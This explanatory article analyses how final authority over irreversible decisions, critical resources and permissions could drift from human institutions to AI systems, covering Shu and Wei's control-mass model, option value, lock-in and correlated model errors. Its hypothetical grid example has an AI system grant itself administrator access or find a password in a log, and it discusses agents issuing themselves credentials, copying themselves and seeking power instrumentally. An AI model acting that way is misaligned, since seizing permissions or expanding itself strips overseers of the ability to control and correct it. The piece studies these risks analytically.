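# How authority over irreversible decisions, critical resources and permissions could pass from human institutions to AI systems

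## What it means for authority to pass to an AI system

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run code, send messages, spend money or operate machinery. Companies and governments are giving these agents more and more to do. Some researchers worry that agents could gain the final say over matters that people meant to decide themselves, especially irreversible decisions, resources that confer real power, and the expansion of the agents' own permissions (authorisations to use a tool, an account or a resource). A transfer of authority in this sense is a shift in who determines what happens. It can occur without any change in law, contract or job title, and without the institution noticing.

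Suppose an electricity grid operator, which balances supply and demand and decides which lines and power stations may go out of service, installs an AI system in its control room. In the first year, the system recommends switching actions, and staff carry out those they agree with. In the second year, the system carries out the actions itself after a member of staff approves them. In the third year, it acts unless somebody stops it. In the fourth year, it lacks data from a neighbouring substation, so it uses an administrator account to grant itself access to the equipment there. The organisation chart stays the same for all four years, and the control-room manager is accountable for every switching action.

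Authority could easily have moved in the second year, though most people would say it moved in the third. Suppose the system at first makes 40 proposals in an eight-hour shift. One controller then has twelve minutes for each, enough to look up the load on the line and disagree. The system does well, management extends it to more equipment, and the count rises to 400, which leaves 72 seconds for each. The controller still clicks "approve" and could still refuse, but a refusal needs a reason, and there is no time to find one, so whatever the system proposes happens. Routine sign-off has replaced substantive review, which is review by someone with the information, time and power to refuse.

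In the third year, this becomes written procedure, and the switch now moves if nobody does anything, whereas before it stayed where it was. The change in the fourth year is different in kind, because staff no longer set the limits of what the system can act on.

Engineers have long graded automation in steps like these. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), which deals with AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes "human in the loop" (a person must approve each action), "human on the loop" (a person supervises the system and can step in) and full automation. Such scales are useful, but they grade the procedure and not the time a person has to carry it out, so the control room with twelve minutes per decision and the one with 72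 seconds both count as human in the loop.

Officially, real control rooms are still near the beginning of the sequence. California's grid operator, CAISO, says in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that its staff will keep final decision authority in a pilot project and that AI suggestions will remain advisory. Khuhro (2026), an executive at the firm that supplies the software, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that AI agents now help review planned outages there in daily operation. More than 700 new requests arrive each day, and reviewing outages takes around 40 hours of analyst time. The agents work through the 500 or so requests for the following day in under eight minutes, before the reviewers start work. The reviewers make the final decision and see the evidence behind each recommendation. But 40 hours across 700 requests is about three and a half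 minutes each, so a reviewer has good reason to rely on the agents' analysis.

Checking an AI system's decisions afterwards may not help much. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what information a system used, what it did or why. For now, Wilden reports, outputs that nobody can audit are also holding back wider use.

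### Formal and effective authority

Economists have long studied the difference between holding authority on paper and exercising it in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real or effective authority, the power to determine what happens. It argues that effective authority goes to whoever holds the information.

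In their model, a boss and a subordinate must pick one of several projects that look alike from outside. Some would be very bad for the boss, so choosing blindly is dangerous. Each can put effort into learning what the projects are worth, and the boss succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed boss picks the best project. It is sensible for an uninformed boss to rubber-stamp an informed subordinate's proposal, because the alternative is to guess or do nothing. The subordinate therefore determines the decision with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If the boss is informed 90% of the time and the subordinate 95%, that is under 10% of decisions. If overload reduces *E* to 10%, the subordinate determines about 86% of them, even though the boss has the same right to overrule as before.

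A second result, which bears even more directly on AI, is that the boss's gain from a little more checking is proportional to 1 − *αe*, where *α* is the share of the best achievable profit that the boss can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. This factor is 0.75 for a mediocre subordinate (*α* and *e* both 0.5) and just under 0.10 for an excellent one (both 0.95). A rational boss therefore checks less when the subordinate is better informed and better intentioned. People would likewise supervise an AI system less if it performed well, and those who stopped checking could defend that choice on the evidence they had.

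A reviewer may have enough information to object and still stay quiet. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the aviation term "authority gradient" for a difference in skill and standing so large that junior people do not voice their concerns. A new controller could well be just as reluctant to question a system with a better record than any colleague.

Aghion and Tirole's theory may not fully apply to software, because it describes a subordinate who wants perks, a career or less work. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent has no interest of its own in gathering authority, and that the power it appears to gain really goes to whoever designs and configures it. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, accepts that a system which draws up the options can acquire real authority while managers still give formal approval, but focuses on the vendor's influence.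 An organisation using a commercial model can change its own prompts and workflows but not the values the vendor trained into the model. Park compared one openly available model before and after such training and found that the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when circumstances gave a legitimate reason to.

This description is probably right for many systems in use today. If the vendor can see what the system does and change it, the vendor has the final say, and authority has passed from one group of people to another. But the argument from information also applies to vendors and configurers. Someone who set the system up in January and cannot follow what it is doing in June is in the same position as the overloaded boss.

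### Decisions, resources and self-expansion

Much effective authority, such as choosing the order of maintenance reminders, can pass to software with little consequence. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) identify three kinds of authority that do matter and build a set of equations around them.

One is authority over irreversible decisions, which are impossible or very hard to undo, whether physically, legally, financially or politically. Examples include using military force and selling a very large financial position. This authority makes the other two harder to recover because whoever holds it can remove the means of recovery. A system with the power to scrap the manual control desk, or to sign a twenty-year contract for equipment that only it can run, can settle who will control the grid for a long time.

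Another kind of authority is control of critical resources, which are resources that greatly widen what an actor can do when it controls them directly. Examples include computing clusters and privileged credentials, the accounts that can open or close all other accounts. Withdrawing a permission or reversing a decision usually requires such a resource. If an AI system holds the administrator account, staff must go through the system to lock it out. If hospitals depend on power that the system dispatches, switching it off is a drastic step because it could cut off their electricity.

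The last is self-expansion, in which a system increases its own permissions, capability, connections or number of copies without outside approval. For example, an agent might issue itself new login credentials or start copies of itself on rented servers. Self-expansion makes authority harder to take back, because staff have to find the new permissions before they can revoke them, and the system keeps adding more. A system that began with harmless tasks could also reach irreversible decisions and critical resources this way, without anyone having granted it authority over them.

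The boundaries are less clear than the definitions suggest. Shu and Wei define an irreversible decision by its large expected cost of reversal but do not say how large. Even sending an email is irreversible in a sense. An organisation applying the scheme would have to set its own threshold, and people would probably disagree about where to set it.

Shu and Wei call the point where most of this power lies the "sovereignty node". Sovereignty here means final effective authority within a system. The holder's decisions stand unless the holder chooses to change them. This meaning is unrelated to "sovereign AI", which refers to a country's independence in chips, data or models. Sovereignty also requires more than effective authority. In the third year the grid's AI system determines nearly everything that happens, but if managers can still remove it from the control room and run the grid without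 it, they remain sovereign.

### Why irreversibility matters to someone who is still learning

Even if an AI system is better than the staff on average, an institution may have reason not to hand over authority permanently. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a similar question about land and showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be warier of a step that cannot be undone. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. An owner can develop a tract of land in either of two periods. Development is permanent, and its true costs and benefits become known only at the start of the second period.

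This example puts the grid operator in the owner's place. The figures are invented, and each is measured against leaving staff in charge. Handing control to the AI system saves $10 million in the first year. At the start of the second year, everyone learns whether the system is reliable under rare conditions, and there is a 50% chance that it is. If it is reliable, having it in charge is worth $40 million that year. If it is not, having it in charge costs $30 million.

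| Choice in year one | Year one | Year two if reliable | Year two if unreliable | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep staff in charge, then choose again | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Hand over for good | 10 | 40 | −30 | 15 |
| Hand over, with a free way back | 10 | 40 | 0 | 30 |

An analyst who works only with averages undervalues waiting. In year two the system is worth 5 on average, so waiting appears to be worth 5 and the permanent handover 15. But the operator's freedom to hand over only if the news is good raises the value of waiting from 5 to 20. This increase of 15 is the option value. It equals E[max(*K*, *H*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*H*]), where *K* is the second-year benefit of keeping staff in charge, *H* is the second-year benefit of having handed over, and E stands for the expected value. The option value can never be negative, and it does not depend on any dislike of risk. Fisher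 admits to having been among the generations of cost-benefit analysts who used averages.

In the bottom row of the table, delegation with a way back is better than waiting if control is easy enough to take back, so the argument gives no reason to refuse delegation as such. If *c* is the loss from taking control back, the bottom row is worth 30 − *c*/2, which drops below the value of waiting once *c* passes 20. This loss grows as an organisation adapts to the system. Shu and Wei describe how an organisation redesigns dashboards around the system's outputs, cuts staff and lets the procedures for exceptions decay. The loss from undoing a handover may be 4 in the first month and 25 some years later, though nobody ever decided to make the handover permanent. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls for systems that can fall back to lower levels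 of automation when a fault occurs, with fine-grained human control. Meeting that requirement keeps *c* low, provided there are still people who know how to do the work.

Option value does not always favour waiting. If the first-year saving had been 20, the permanent handover would have been worth more, 25 against 20. The argument for waiting also requires a real prospect of learning, which the OECD lists as a necessary condition alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. In Fisher's version, the owner learns more as time passes, whatever they do. With an AI system, much of the knowledge comes from use, so an operator who only waits may learn little. This is a fair objection to blanket caution and a reason to favour small trials that are easy to reverse.

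The grid operator is worse off than the landowner in one respect, because giving up final authority also means giving up later decisions, including whether to act on anything learned by then. The landowner who builds on a meadow loses the meadow but still makes every other decision.

### Gradual delegation, seizure and deliberate handover

Authority can pass to an AI system in different ways, and the grid story fits more than one. In gradual delegation, people with formal authority grant one sensible permission after another. Shu and Wei's typical sequence starts with automated recommendations, then adds low-risk execution, wider access to tools, exception handling and automatic retries, until the system manages its own credentials. Each step, often taken under pressure from competitors, brings an identifiable gain and only a small loss of control.

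Delegation alone need not end badly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the transfer of authority as the start of a chain in which people's ability to steer then erodes, and they finally lose any realistic means of restoring it. The paper refers to permanent disempowerment only at the end of that chain and insists that each link needs its own evidence. People can stop partway if they keep their decision rights and a replacement for the system.

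Seizure means that the system takes permissions or resources that nobody entitled to grant them has granted, or prevents people from withdrawing the ones it has. In the grid operator's fourth year, whether this happened depends on how the system got the administrator account. It is further delegation if staff gave the system the account to manage access, but seizure if the system found the password in a log file, even though the equipment and the outcome are the same. A system need not be hostile to seize authority. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extra resources, continued operation and freedom of action could help a system with many different tasks, so it might pursue them as means, though they add that not every capable system will necessarily do so. This weakens the assurance in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that an agent has no reason to gather authority for its own sake,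 because an agent could still have reason to gather authority as a means to something else.

The research literature often treats these two routes separately, though both could occur in the same control room at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), for example, classes loss of control as a malfunction but risks to human autonomy as systemic, alongside effects on the labour market.

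In a deliberate handover, people knowingly give up formal authority. Aghion and Tirole's example is an employee whose contract grants an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. The boss loses control, but the employee works harder to find good projects because nobody can overrule the choice. With an AI system, the attraction would more likely be speed. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* accepts full automation for routine operation and for the instant physical stabilisation of infrastructure, where a human decision would come too late, but only within preset limits and with a fallback. Engineers keep sovereignty as long as they can rewrite those limits. To hand over sovereignty too, they would have to give up that right in a statute, charter or contract, which others could read and contest.

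## A formal model of how decision power concentrates

In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (May 2026), Shu and Wei try to express gradual delegation in equations. The paper is purely theoretical, and they call the lack of empirical work its most important limitation. The equations still show what would have to be true for authority to drift towards an AI system.

### Decision-energy density and control mass

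Shu and Wei treat an institution as a set of nodes. A node is anything that makes decisions, such as a committee or an AI system. Its decision-energy density, *D*, is the rate at which it makes decisions (*r*), multiplied by their average impact (*v*) and their reach (*k*), meaning how widely the effects spread:

*D* = *r* × *v* × *k*

A node may produce thousands of decisions that other people throw out. Control mass, *M*, therefore counts only the share of decisions, *u*, that takes effect without substantive reversal from outside:

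*M* = *D* × *u*

Suppose a committee makes five major decisions a day, all of which take effect, while an AI system makes 20,000 small ones. At first, 2% of the AI system's decisions take effect without substantive review, and later 10% do.

| Node | Decisions per day | Impact | Reach | Share taking effect | Control mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 5 | 100 | 1 | 100% | 500 |
| AI system, early | 20,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 2% | 200 |
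| AI system, later | 20,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 10% | 1,000 |

The AI system overtakes the committee when the share reaches 5%, even though nobody has upgraded the system, the committee keeps all its formal authority, and reviewers still examine nine in ten proposals. If reviewers merely clicked "approve" on those proposals, the share would be close to 100% and the control mass close to 10,000.

The result depends heavily on the impact scores. A score of 0.5 makes 200 of the system's decisions equal to one of the committee's, and it is hard to say whether 200 routine purchase orders equal one decision to close a power station. With a score of 0.05, the system's later control mass would be 100, and the committee's would remain much larger. Shu and Wei leave the calibration of these scores to later studies of particular sectors.

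Control mass also differs from sovereignty. A committee that can still withdraw the system's permissions keeps the final say even if its control mass is only half the system's, because control mass doesn't include an unused power to interrupt. Shu and Wei also say that what matters is whether people remain the highest authority able to interrupt the system, which is a better test than comparing control mass.

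### Deployment friction and the five propositions

Deployment friction is the cost, delay and effort of putting a capability to use. Earlier high-risk technologies spread slowly because they needed a lot of capital, specialised suppliers and organisations willing to change. AI capabilities, however, are cheap to copy and to build into new workflows. Shu and Wei think this fundamentally changes the safety problem, because the number of consequential decisions can grow faster than institutions can adapt.

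Their argument consists of five claims, given here in simplified notation. *F* is friction, *s* is the leading node's share of tasks, *T* is how easily someone can trace an outcome to a responsible person, and *P* is the chance of at least one irreversible loss in *n* actions, each with a chance *p* of causing one.

| Proposition in words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Lower friction raises decision-energy density | *D* rises as *F* falls |
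| Feedback concentrates tasks in the leading node | *s* approaches 1 |
| An AI system can become the real centre of control while formal authority stays put | *M*(AI) > *M*(people) |
| Responsibility becomes harder to trace | *T* falls as machines originate more decisions |
| Small risks accumulate | *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* approaches 1 |

The claim about friction holds only if the rate of decisions grows faster than their average impact and reach shrink. Organisations tend to automate their less important decisions first, so average impact may fall as the rate rises. If an organisation makes twice as many decisions and their average impact drops to a third of what it was, decision-energy density falls by a third.

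To explain why organisations would let the unreviewed share rise, Shu and Wei write an institution's costs as

*C* = *w*ₕ*H* + *w*ₐ*A* + *L*

where *H* is human review effort, *A* is the volume of work that AI handles, *L* is the cost of delay, and the two weights are prices. Suppose an office pays for 100 hours of review a week at $60 an hour and loses another $2,000 to delay. Halving the review saves $3,000 and probably some of the delay as well. Under competition, an office that keeps the full 100 hours is at a disadvantage, so review shrinks first on routine tasks and then on less routine ones.

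No term in *C* rises when review falls, so the model accounts for mistakes only through the service standards that Shu and Wei say institutions must meet while cutting costs. These standards would help preserve review where errors are frequent and visible, because customers would complain and managers would restore the checks. They would do much less to preserve it where the danger is a rare, irreversible loss, which could be years away while the institution gains the $3,000 every week.

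The claim that traceability declines is weaker because Shu and Wei assume it rather than derive it. A long chain of automated steps could hide who caused an outcome, but software can also log every input and action, which few committees do. The expert Wilden quotes on utilities doubts that most of them could reconstruct what a system did, which gives some reason to think the assumption holds in that industry today. Even there, the cause would be poor record-keeping, which a utility could fix without taking decisions away from the AI system. A fuller model would make *T* depend on the records as well as on the machine's share of decisions.

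### How a small lead grows

The claim about concentration has the most mathematics behind it. Shu and Wei describe two kinds of feedback. Path dependence means that the surrounding work adapts to whichever node already does a task, so its fit, *m*, improves with use. Scale feedback means that use also improves the node's performance, *q*, for instance by supplying examples for further training. If *s* is the node's share of tasks in round *t*, then

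*m*(*t* + 1) = *m*(*t*) + *δs*(*t*)

*q*(*t* + 1) = *q*(*t*) + *ψs*(*t*)

where *δ* and *ψ* set the strength of each effect.

Tasks go to nodes according to a softmax rule, a standard formula for turning scores into shares. If two nodes' utilities differ by *g*, the better one gets a share of 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)). A gap of zero gives an even split, and a gap of 0.1 gives the better node 52.5%, a lead few managers would notice. Suppose each round adds the difference between the two shares to the gap, which amounts to setting *δ* + *ψ* = 1.

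| Round | Utility gap | Leader's share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 52.5% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 58.3% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 67.9% |
| 7 | 1.61 | 83.4% |
| 9 | 3.09 | 95.7% |

The gap grows by about half in each round while it is small. The leader gains less than six points in the first three rounds and more than fifteen between the fifth and the seventh. An institution that waited for clear evidence of concentration would probably act late.

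Economists call this kind of feedback increasing returns. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how it can lock an economy into one technology. Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur's article with changing the old assumption that markets choose the best technology into one that holds only under certain conditions.

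In Arthur's model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. For a buyer who prefers B, A is worth *a* + *s* × (number of A adopters) and B is worth *b* + *s* × (number of B adopters), where *b* is larger than *a* and *s* is now the value that each earlier adopter adds. This buyer will choose A anyway once A's lead exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*. After that, everybody chooses A, so its lead keeps growing.

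Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example. Each buyer values their preferred technology at 10 and the other at 8, plus 0.1 for each earlier adoption of that technology. Once one technology leads by more than 20 adoptions, every later buyer chooses it. Until then, each new buyer is equally likely to choose either, so one technology eventually gets that far ahead, after a little over 400 adoptions on average. Neither technology is better for buyers as a whole, and the order in which buyers happen to arrive determines which one wins.

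The winning option can also be worse for everyone. In another of Arthur's examples, A starts at 10 and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. Every buyer chooses A, because nobody gains personally by adopting B early. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if people had chosen it from the start.

Shu and Wei say that power concentrates in the most efficient node. Arthur's results support a weaker claim, that power goes to whichever node gets ahead early. For example, a fully automated process that is cheaper in its first year could displace a combination of staff and software that would have been better by the fifth.

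Liebowitz and Margolis objected in 1995 that real people have foresight. As Puffert recounts it, they argued that anyone who could see B's advantage could profit from it, for example by selling B below cost at first and raising the price later. They did not count a bad outcome as inefficient if correcting it would cost more than it gained. They also disputed the most famous case, the QWERTY keyboard, citing studies that found its rival, the Dvorak layout, at most 2% to 6% more efficient. Puffert replies that the important cases usually involve imperfect foresight, so nobody knows which outcome to aim for.

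With authority, there may also be nobody with enough reason to steer the outcome. A technology supplier can recover an early loss from later customers, but much of the benefit of keeping people in charge of a power grid goes to the public, and no company can charge for it. The grid operator has some incentive, since it would have to answer for a disaster. Foresight therefore helps most where the institution that hands over authority also bears the losses.

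Power does not concentrate if returns diminish. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the article, finds that technologies then share the market, because whichever is ahead becomes less attractive. For example, hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Even increasing returns can end in a shared market if the gains level off. In the softmax example, if each round's addition counts half as much as the one before, the leader's share stops growing at about 56% of tasks. This could easily happen with AI, since an institution can automate its simple cases first, leaving those that suit software less well.

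A cap on shares also prevents concentration. If a rule limits any one system to 60% of tasks, the leader's share stops there, but the utility gap keeps widening by 0.2 a round, giving managers increasing reason to drop the rule. Modest support for the losing side may not work if it comes late. Arthur found that small subsidies cannot revive a technology after lock-in, while large ones may shift the whole market to it. An institution that has run everything through an AI system for a decade is unlikely to recover its independence by funding a few manual shifts.

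To preserve human authority, such a cap also has to reserve a share of decisions for people. If it only limited each AI system's share, an institution could divide its work equally among three competing systems so that none dominated, and its staff would still decide nothing.

### Small risks over many actions

Suppose each decision carries a one-in-a-million chance of an irreversible loss. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a million decisions is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The AI system that makes 20,000 decisions a day reaches a million in 50 days. The committee, at five a day, would need almost 550 years. An AI system could therefore have a much lower chance of loss per decision than the committee and still expose the institution to far more risk per year.

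People making a single decision are poor at seeing how small risks add up over many. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein applied the same formula to American drivers in the 1970s. The chance of a disabling injury was about 1 in 100,000 per car trip, which hardly seemed worth a seat belt, but about 33% over 40,000 trips, or roughly fifty years of driving. In a small study of 79 people, 39% of those who saw the lifetime figures expected to wear a belt more often, while only 4 of the 41 who saw the single-trip figures expected to change. The groups also read opposite arguments about seat belts, which may explain some of the difference. A manager who approves one more automated action is much like the driver, and every action that goes well is further evidence that the precaution was unnecessary.

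The formula assumes that the risk stays the same from one action to the next, but research on how often AI agents fail at long tasks suggests that this is uncertain. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after another analyst found that curves with a falling failure rate fitted the data better.

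That November, Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves cannot settle the question. If some tasks are harder than others, the overall failure rate can seem to fall with length even though it is constant or rising within every task. In Zhao's four experiments, two openly available models did worse on the same opening steps when the task was twice as long. Much of the drop came from the longer lists the models had to work with. Most failures of this kind are reversible, so these results cannot be used to estimate *p*, but they suggest that *p* could depend on how much work an institution hands over at once.

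The assumption that losses are independent is a more serious problem, because thousands of copies of one AI model share its faults. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model has a hidden fault, that the fault would cause a loss in one action out of a thousand, and that without it the model is harmless. The average risk per action is still one in a million. The chance of any loss in a million actions is only 0.1%, compared with 63% if losses were independent, but if the fault exists, the institution should expect about a thousand losses.

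Which case is worse depends on what the institution can survive. The independent formula overstates the danger if a single loss would be fatal, and understates it if the institution could recover from scattered losses but not from a thousand close together. An electricity network can usually cope with one failed substation, but the same mistaken command at hundreds of substations could black out a country.

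Using a different model as a checker helps only if the two models fail on different cases. Two independent checkers that each miss one fault in a hundred would both miss only one in ten thousand. Real models are less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have given 33%. Errors coincided more often among more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies.

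Other kinds of work show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions, though some of the answers may have been in the training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes results from Nogueira and colleagues, who combined five AI-written programs by majority vote and got less than half of the reliability gain they would have seen if the programs had failed independently.

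*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such estimates can shrink almost to zero when an analyst chooses a different baseline for independence or a different set of models and questions. For example, models may fail together simply because some questions are hard for all of them. This is a good reason not to treat 60% or 0.82 as a fixed property of AI. But a second model used as a checker still adds little protection if it fails on the same hard cases as the first, whatever the cause.

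### The three boundaries and the stabilisation theorem

Shu and Wei's remedy is to place boundaries around irreversible decisions, critical resources and self-expansion. Let *x* be the number of irreversible decisions an AI system carries out without outside authorisation, *y* the critical resources it can mobilise alone, and *z* the rate at which it expands its own permissions or capacity. In simplified form, the boundaries are

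*x* = 0, *y* = 0 and *z* ≤ *ε*

where *ε* is a fixed limit. The stabilisation theorem holds that under these conditions the AI system's control mass stays below that of the human institutions around it, or *M*(AI) < *M*(people), so final authority stays with people.

Boundaries are attractive because they don't require proof that the AI system is always right. Shu and Wei consider such a proof unrealistic for open-ended systems, though they see value in formal verification for narrow ones. Boundaries can also greatly reduce accumulated risk. If outside reviewers stop 99% of the actions that would cause an irreversible loss, the chance of a loss over a million independent actions falls from 63% to about 1%.

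However, the theorem has a large mathematical gap because it places no limit on reversible decisions, which also count towards control mass. The AI system in the first example could reach 1,000, twice the committee's total, without making any irreversible decisions, touching any critical resources or expanding at all. If the institution then sent it twice as much reversible work, its control mass would rise to 2,000, and the inequality would be false even though all three boundaries held.

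The inequality does follow if it covers only the three protected domains, but then the assumptions leave little to prove. For example, if an AI system cannot make irreversible decisions without approval, its independent control over them is zero, which is less than whatever control people have. The difficult part is making the assumptions true and keeping them true.

Whether people can control the system's irreversible decisions depends partly on how many there are. If one in a thousand of its 20,000 daily decisions counts as irreversible, people have 20 to review, which a small team could do properly. If one in ten does, they have 2,000, and approval will probably become a formality. Defining "irreversible" broadly to protect more decisions could therefore weaken the review of each one.

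Shu and Wei's account of path dependence raises a further difficulty for the theorem, whose boundaries apply to individual decisions. Work becomes harder to take back as an organisation adapts, so a series of reversible handovers can become irreversible without any single step crossing a boundary. An institution would also have to monitor how hard it has become to reverse the handovers as a whole.

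The limit on self-expansion is also too weak, because it restricts how fast a system grows but not how large it can become. A system that adds 1% to its capacity each week grows by 68% in a year and about 177-fold in ten years. Even a system that grows by a fixed amount, such as one new permission a week, can grow without limit. The inequality continues to hold only if people's control mass grows at least as fast, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that. A ceiling on total capacity that only outsiders could raise would fix this weakness.

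Institutions should still concentrate their scarce reviewers on actions that would make other mistakes permanent, and they should not let one system approve, pay for and carry out such actions alone. This is a sensible design principle, but the theorem does not prove that people who follow it will keep final authority over everything else.

### Objections and predictions

One of several objections Shu and Wei discuss is that "energy" is only a metaphor. They agree that it is not a physical quantity and compare it to market power and transaction costs, which economists find useful without any physical basis. The comparison is only partly fair, because economists can estimate market power from prices and costs. Decision-energy density will need a comparable method before anyone can say whether an institution's figure is 500 or 5,000.

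Another objection is that AI systems cannot take control because they depend on people for electricity, hardware and repairs. Shu and Wei answer that large bureaucracies and financial networks also depend on people, yet produce results that no individual controls. This is persuasive about any one person, who may be unable to stop a bank's computers by staying home, but less so about people acting together, since a government can close a bank. People can use AI systems' dependence on them as leverage if they can coordinate and withstand a shutdown.

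The paper also considers whether it exaggerates how unusual AI is. It argues that AI is getting both better at making decisions and easier to deploy, and that this combination makes concentration faster, less visible and easier to repeat across sectors. It doesn't compare AI with earlier software, which was also easy to copy, so this argument is more of a hypothesis than an answer to the objection.

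The paper ends with four testable predictions. The first is that organisations which reduce friction without strengthening their boundaries will rely more on workflows that AI triggers, take more of their decisions from machines and make fewer substantive interventions. In software operations, Shu and Wei suggest measuring how many deployments, repairs and credential changes AI tools initiate, and how often people override them. But the override rate would also fall if the tools improved. Researchers could distinguish this from weaker human review by planting known errors among the tools' proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

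They also predict that outcomes will become harder to attribute to particular people, as those in the approval chain still ratify decisions but no longer reconstruct the reasons for them. A direct test would be to pick past decisions at random and ask the people who signed them to explain, from the records, why the alternatives were worse. If they could do this as well after automation as before, the assumption about traceability would be wrong for that organisation.

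The model predicts that wherever boundaries are weak, tasks, staff trust and the handling of exceptions will gather around a few highly efficient AI systems. This prediction would fail if organisations with weak boundaries kept their work spread across many systems and people for years, as the version of the model with diminishing returns predicts.

Finally, Shu and Wei predict that as systems act more often and become more tightly connected, the risk of irreversible loss will rise faster than local error rates alone would suggest. Some of that rise would occur simply because more actions create more chances for loss. A test would therefore have to compare actual losses with 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance of at least one loss if each of *n* actions independently has probability *p* of causing one, and also count how many losses occur together. The test would be slow because such losses are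 rare. Shu and Wei propose simulations that vary friction, depth of review and permission to self-expand, and suggest looking for earlier signs in particular sectors. In finance, researchers could check whether trades or loan decisions become practically irreversible before anyone reviews them. In military command and critical infrastructure, they could check whether AI recommendations set the pace and the list of options so firmly that the reviewer has little left to decide.

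## Why no hostile intent is needed

Shu and Wei's equations do not depend on anyone intending harm. Control mass grows because offices save money on review and because work goes to whichever system already does it. Two older arguments also require no hostile intent. The first is that competition and convenience can push well-meaning people into giving up control, even if their AI systems follow instructions perfectly. The second is that an AI system with a harmless aim may have reason to acquire power in order to achieve it. These two arguments rest on different assumptions, so a flaw in one would not refute the other.

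### Structural risk and a game between two firms

When a technology causes harm, people usually look for someone who misused it or a component that failed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that this search tends to stop at the last step of a much longer causal chain. They add a third category, structural risk, which comes from incentives and the way a system is arranged. One test is to imagine that a single person had behaved differently, for example that an engineer had been more careful. If that would have prevented the harm, misuse or failure is enough to explain it, but if the danger would have stayed about the same, its causes are structural.

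One historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Armies mobilised on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. One prominent interpretation is that this helped to start and widen a war that came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. Historians still debate how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, the railway system contributed to a catastrophe while working as designed.

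A more recent example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The crash was also an accident, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* accepts that structural risk overlaps with accidents and misuse. Structural risk is probably more useful as a question to ask about any harm than as a separate category.

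Competition can remove human review even when everyone involved would rather keep it. Suppose two firms sell the same AI-run service. If both keep substantive human review, each earns $10 million a year. If only one drops it, that firm becomes cheaper and faster, takes customers from the other and earns $13 million, while the other earns $6 million. If both drop it, neither gains customers and both pay for more mistakes, so each earns $8 million. The table gives one firm's profit in each case.

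| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps review | 10 | 6 |
| Firm drops review | 13 | 8 |

The firm earns more by dropping review whether its rival keeps review (13 instead of 10) or drops it (8 instead of 6). The rival faces the same payoffs, so both drop review and earn 8, when they could have earned 10 each by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and better managers would not solve it, because even a manager who values review and understands the game perfectly has to choose between 6 and 8 once the rival has dropped review.

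*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) applies the same payoff ordering to individual users, who either check an AI system's output or pass it on unchecked. In one possible outcome, which Hila calls delegation lock-in, careful users stop checking because most other people work faster without it. The analysis also allows for a stable minority who keep checking, and for institutions that impose rules on everyone. It is purely theoretical, so it cannot show which outcome is most likely.

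There are at least two ways to keep both firms from dropping review. One is for a regulator to fine any firm that drops it. A fine above $3 million makes keeping review the better choice whatever the rival does. A fine between $2 million and $3 million makes it the better choice only if the rival has dropped review, so one firm would keep review and the other would drop it and pay the fine.

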